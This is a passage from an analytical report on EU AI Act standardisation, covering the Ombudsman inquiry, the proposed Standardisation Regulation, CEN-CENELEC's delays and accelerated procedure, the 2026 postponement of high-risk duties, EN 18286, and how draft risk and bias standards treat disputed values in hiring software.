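The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

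The Ombudsman's finding of no maladministration is the best independent evidence against Ebers's view that the Commission's review is largely formal. The Ombudsman's staff had inspected internal documents, including material from the standards organisations, that Corporate Europe Observatory could not see. But the finding means that the Commission acted properly within the existing system. Ebers objects to the system itself, under which an institution can follow every rule and still decide a question that he thinks belongs to Parliament. The complainant got part of what it wanted on transparency, but the Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, which maintains that the standards organisations' rules of procedure are for those organisations to decide.

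### The proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in June that the Commission had meanwhile grouped a review of the Standardisation Regulation with reviews of the New Legislative Framework and of market surveillance. In October the Commission proposed a replacement for the regulation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four and to widen participation by smaller firms. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications and let firms use interim results to support a claim of conformity. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system and let other standards organisations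 contribute.

Clearer rules on common specifications could strengthen public control, because the Commission could more credibly threaten to replace a poor standard. But they would give more power to the Commission, whereas Ebers wanted legislators to decide the fundamental questions. Opening standard-setting to other organisations could work against the 2022 reform, which confined decisions on requested standards to national bodies, because those other organisations may give companies a vote.

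The Commission emphasised small firms' participation, but their representatives are not fully satisfied. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation. One of those associations, SMEunited, argued in a sponsored EUbusiness article, *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal risks limiting small firms' role to standards that support EU legislation.

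Ebers aimed his reforms, such as voting rights and rights of appeal, more at groups that represent society. Drafting standards faster could even make it harder for these groups to take part, since a consumer group with one part-time expert would have less time to read each draft. Parliament and the Member States still have to negotiate the regulation, and they could add voting and appeal rights to it.

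## Whether the standards bodies could do the work well and on time

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act's standards in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request, which it had based on the 2021 proposal, and moved the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date too. It was hardly realistic, since it was only two months away and even the draft they would finish first had not yet gone out for comment.

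Companies had to prepare without knowing what the standards would require. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, about how they were dealing with the coming standards. The study appeared in March 2025, a month before the original deadline, when the standards were still drafts. Firms outside the committee could not easily follow the work because unfinished standards are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). A small firm selling hiring software, for example, would have had to budget for requirements it could not read.

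### The October 2025 measures

A European standard normally goes through two votes. National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft in the enquiry, then hold a formal vote on the revised final text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten this procedure so that the AI standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the enquiry vote on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

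CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that they had consulted the recognised stakeholder organisations and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This is a reasonable defence of the small drafting group, because people left out of it could still object during the enquiry, but it is less convincing for the skipped vote. Suppose Equinet, the network of equality bodies, objected that a draft let providers ignore a gap between men's and women's selection rates. If the national bodies approved the draft anyway, the standard could be published unchanged and gain legal effect, with the objection left for the next version. Interest groups would lose the most, since they have no vote and depend on comments.

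### How the delay changed the law

Under the 2024 Act, the duties for hiring software and other listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported. This would have spared providers from applying the Act without that help, but it would also have made the law's starting date depend partly on how fast a private committee worked.

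Parliament and the Member States preferred fixed dates and adopted them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The rules now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

In recital 40, the European Union explains that delays in standards, common specifications, guidance and the establishment of national authorities "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and could significantly raise the cost of implementing them. CEN and CENELEC were responsible only for the standards. The Commission would have had to write the common specifications, and the Member States had to set up the authorities. Because public institutions had also fallen behind, the postponement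 is weaker evidence against private standard-setting than it would be if only the standards had been late.

The delay also has lasting effects. Under recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change. A firm that launches hiring software shortly before the rules apply could therefore sell it unchanged for years afterwards. Applicants unfairly rejected by that software would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination.

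### The first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión*, a report on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. The standard does not seem to have needed the shortened procedure, since CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June.

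A quality management system is the set of responsibilities, procedures and records a firm uses to make sure its products keep meeting their requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets out how a provider should define, run and maintain such a system, including governance, documentation and control over the AI system's whole life cycle. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act. The hiring firm might, for example, have to name someone to approve training data, record how that person decides, and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

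JTC 21 had to write a new standard because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fit the Act. The Commission had found that the two use "risk" in different senses, and its *General FAQ* adds that the goals of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of Article 17. In a webinar, Britain's national standards body, the BSI (2026), found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. The standard does contain measures for managing data, but organisations can choose which to use. A firm could therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still not meet several duties in Article 17.

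EN 18286 shows that JTC 21 can produce a standard that the Commission accepts. But quality management involves fewer disputed values than data or bias. A provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity for its management system, not for its training data or its software's results. The provider can have a careful procedure for testing whether its software treats women fairly even if there is no agreed definition of fair treatment.

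### The remaining drafts

*AI ACT and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, counted 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published documents included technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but most of the standards on the essential requirements were still drafts.

JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The enquiry version dates from May 2026, as does the draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards body. Work on bias and data is further behind. The draft on managing bias, in DIN's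 *Artificial Intelligence*, dates only from November 2026, and DIN lists no public draft yet for the standard on dataset quality.

CEN and CENELEC will miss their target of late 2026 for at least the standards on bias and data. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the bias standard would gain legal effect around November 2027, only weeks before the duties for hiring software begin. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but objections from national bodies or the Commission could easily cancel out that saving. The standard on datasets, which should give the hiring firm ways to measure whether its data are representative and complete, will probably be later still.

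### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards 14 months before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, so JTC 21 began with a text that legislators were still changing. For example, the proposal had required data to be "free of errors and complete", while the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's Joint Research Centre described the characteristics it expected of the standards in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, but only after the EU had adopted the Act.

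The start dates suggest that this left little time. DIN's *AI Risk Management* dates the risk management project to April 2024, a year before the original deadline. The projects on bias and datasets began in November 2024, less than six months before it. Experts may have worked on these subjects earlier, but the original deadline was still very ambitious, since EN 18286 later took more than eight months just to get from the start of its enquiry to its adoption. In 2021 the Commission had expected a large set of standards within three to four years of the proposal. The first citation came about three years and five months after the request, so the estimate would have been reasonable for one standard if counted from the request.

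The scope of the work also caused delay. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from cybersecurity to human oversight, and they had to suit uses as different as hiring and border control. JTC 21 also took on extra work by writing its own texts. In 2024 it declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international organisations ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). Adopting international standards would probably have been faster, but judging by ISO/IEC 42001, they might have protected organisations better than the people their systems affect. Some of the delay therefore came from trying to meet the Act's aims.

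A shortage of volunteers is harder to establish. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) reports that more than 160 people took part in JTC 21's plenary meeting in May 2025. The committee therefore did not lack members, though it may have lacked people with enough time to write. The Commission funds experts through the StandICT programme, which has paid over €7 million to more than 900 of them, an average of roughly €8,000 each. That is too little to free anyone from other work for long.

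Consensus probably slowed the work too, because 160 people need longer to agree on a text than ten do. The decision to give six drafts to a small group suggests that CEN and CENELEC thought so. Davis and Schmidt expected agreement on bias to be especially hard because even technical experts dispute what it means. The order in which the standards have appeared fits this, with quality management first and bias among the last, although the bias project also started late. If consensus is a main cause of the delay, Ebers's remedies would lengthen it by giving more groups a vote and a right of appeal.

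None of these causes shows that the committee lacked the knowledge for the task, which was the doubt Ebers raised in 2021. The drafts were late, but the Commission's review of February 2025 also found problems in them. The Commission's grants to CEN and CENELEC can pay for outside experts where technical knowledge is missing, which suggests that it expected some gaps but thought money could fill them. A legislature might not have been faster. Parliament and the Member States took more than three years to agree on the Act, and still did not choose a measure of bias.

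### Whether the standards settle the ethical questions

The content of the drafts supports Ebers's critique more strongly than their lateness does. In their 2023 article, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt described three ways a standards body could handle disputed values. One is to settle the dispute itself, for instance by setting the largest permitted gap between men's and women's selection rates. Providers would then have a clear rule, but a body without a democratic mandate would have set it.

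A standards body could instead write down whatever consensus already exists. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt studied the history of one large standards organisation and found that it had usually done this. Where people disagree, such a standard leaves the decision to the companies that develop or use the AI, and it may give the public a false sense of safety. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt preferred "ethical disclosure by default", in which the standard would require certain tests, records and public reports so that people with legitimate authority over a particular use could decide for themselves. For example, the provider of hiring software might have to publish selection and error rates for men and women, and an employer and its works council could then judge whether the software was acceptable.

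The draft on risk management comes closest to leaving the decision to companies. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to identify how a system could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate each harm's likelihood and severity, reduce the risks, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Providers must set objective criteria for that judgement, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One firm might accept a gap of ten percentage points between men's and women's selection rates, and another only five. If both gave good reasons and kept proper records, both could probably comply. An informative annex gives guidance on setting such criteria for fundamental rights but adds no requirements.

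This approach is common in product safety. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. It works tolerably well there because everyone agrees that an injury is a harm, so the manufacturer only has to decide how much risk the benefits justify. With hiring software, people disagree about whether a gap in selection rates is a harm at all, so a provider that sets the criterion also decides what counts as fair.

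The bias draft could narrow this discretion. According to DIN's summary, it will contain requirements for assessing and treating bias from the data or the design of the algorithm. The summary says this includes bias that the provider and the organisation using the system do not want, judged by their own specifications. The Act, however, is concerned with bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not the company wants it. An employer might be content with software that prefers applicants without career breaks, although this would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The word "includes" leaves room for the standard to cover such cases, and the final text may well do so.

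Given the Commission's checklist, JTC 21 is unlikely to set a maximum gap in selection rates, but it could require every provider of hiring software to calculate the gap in the same way and report it. Employers and authorities could then compare products, which they cannot do if each provider picks its own measure, though choosing the calculation would still involve a value judgement.
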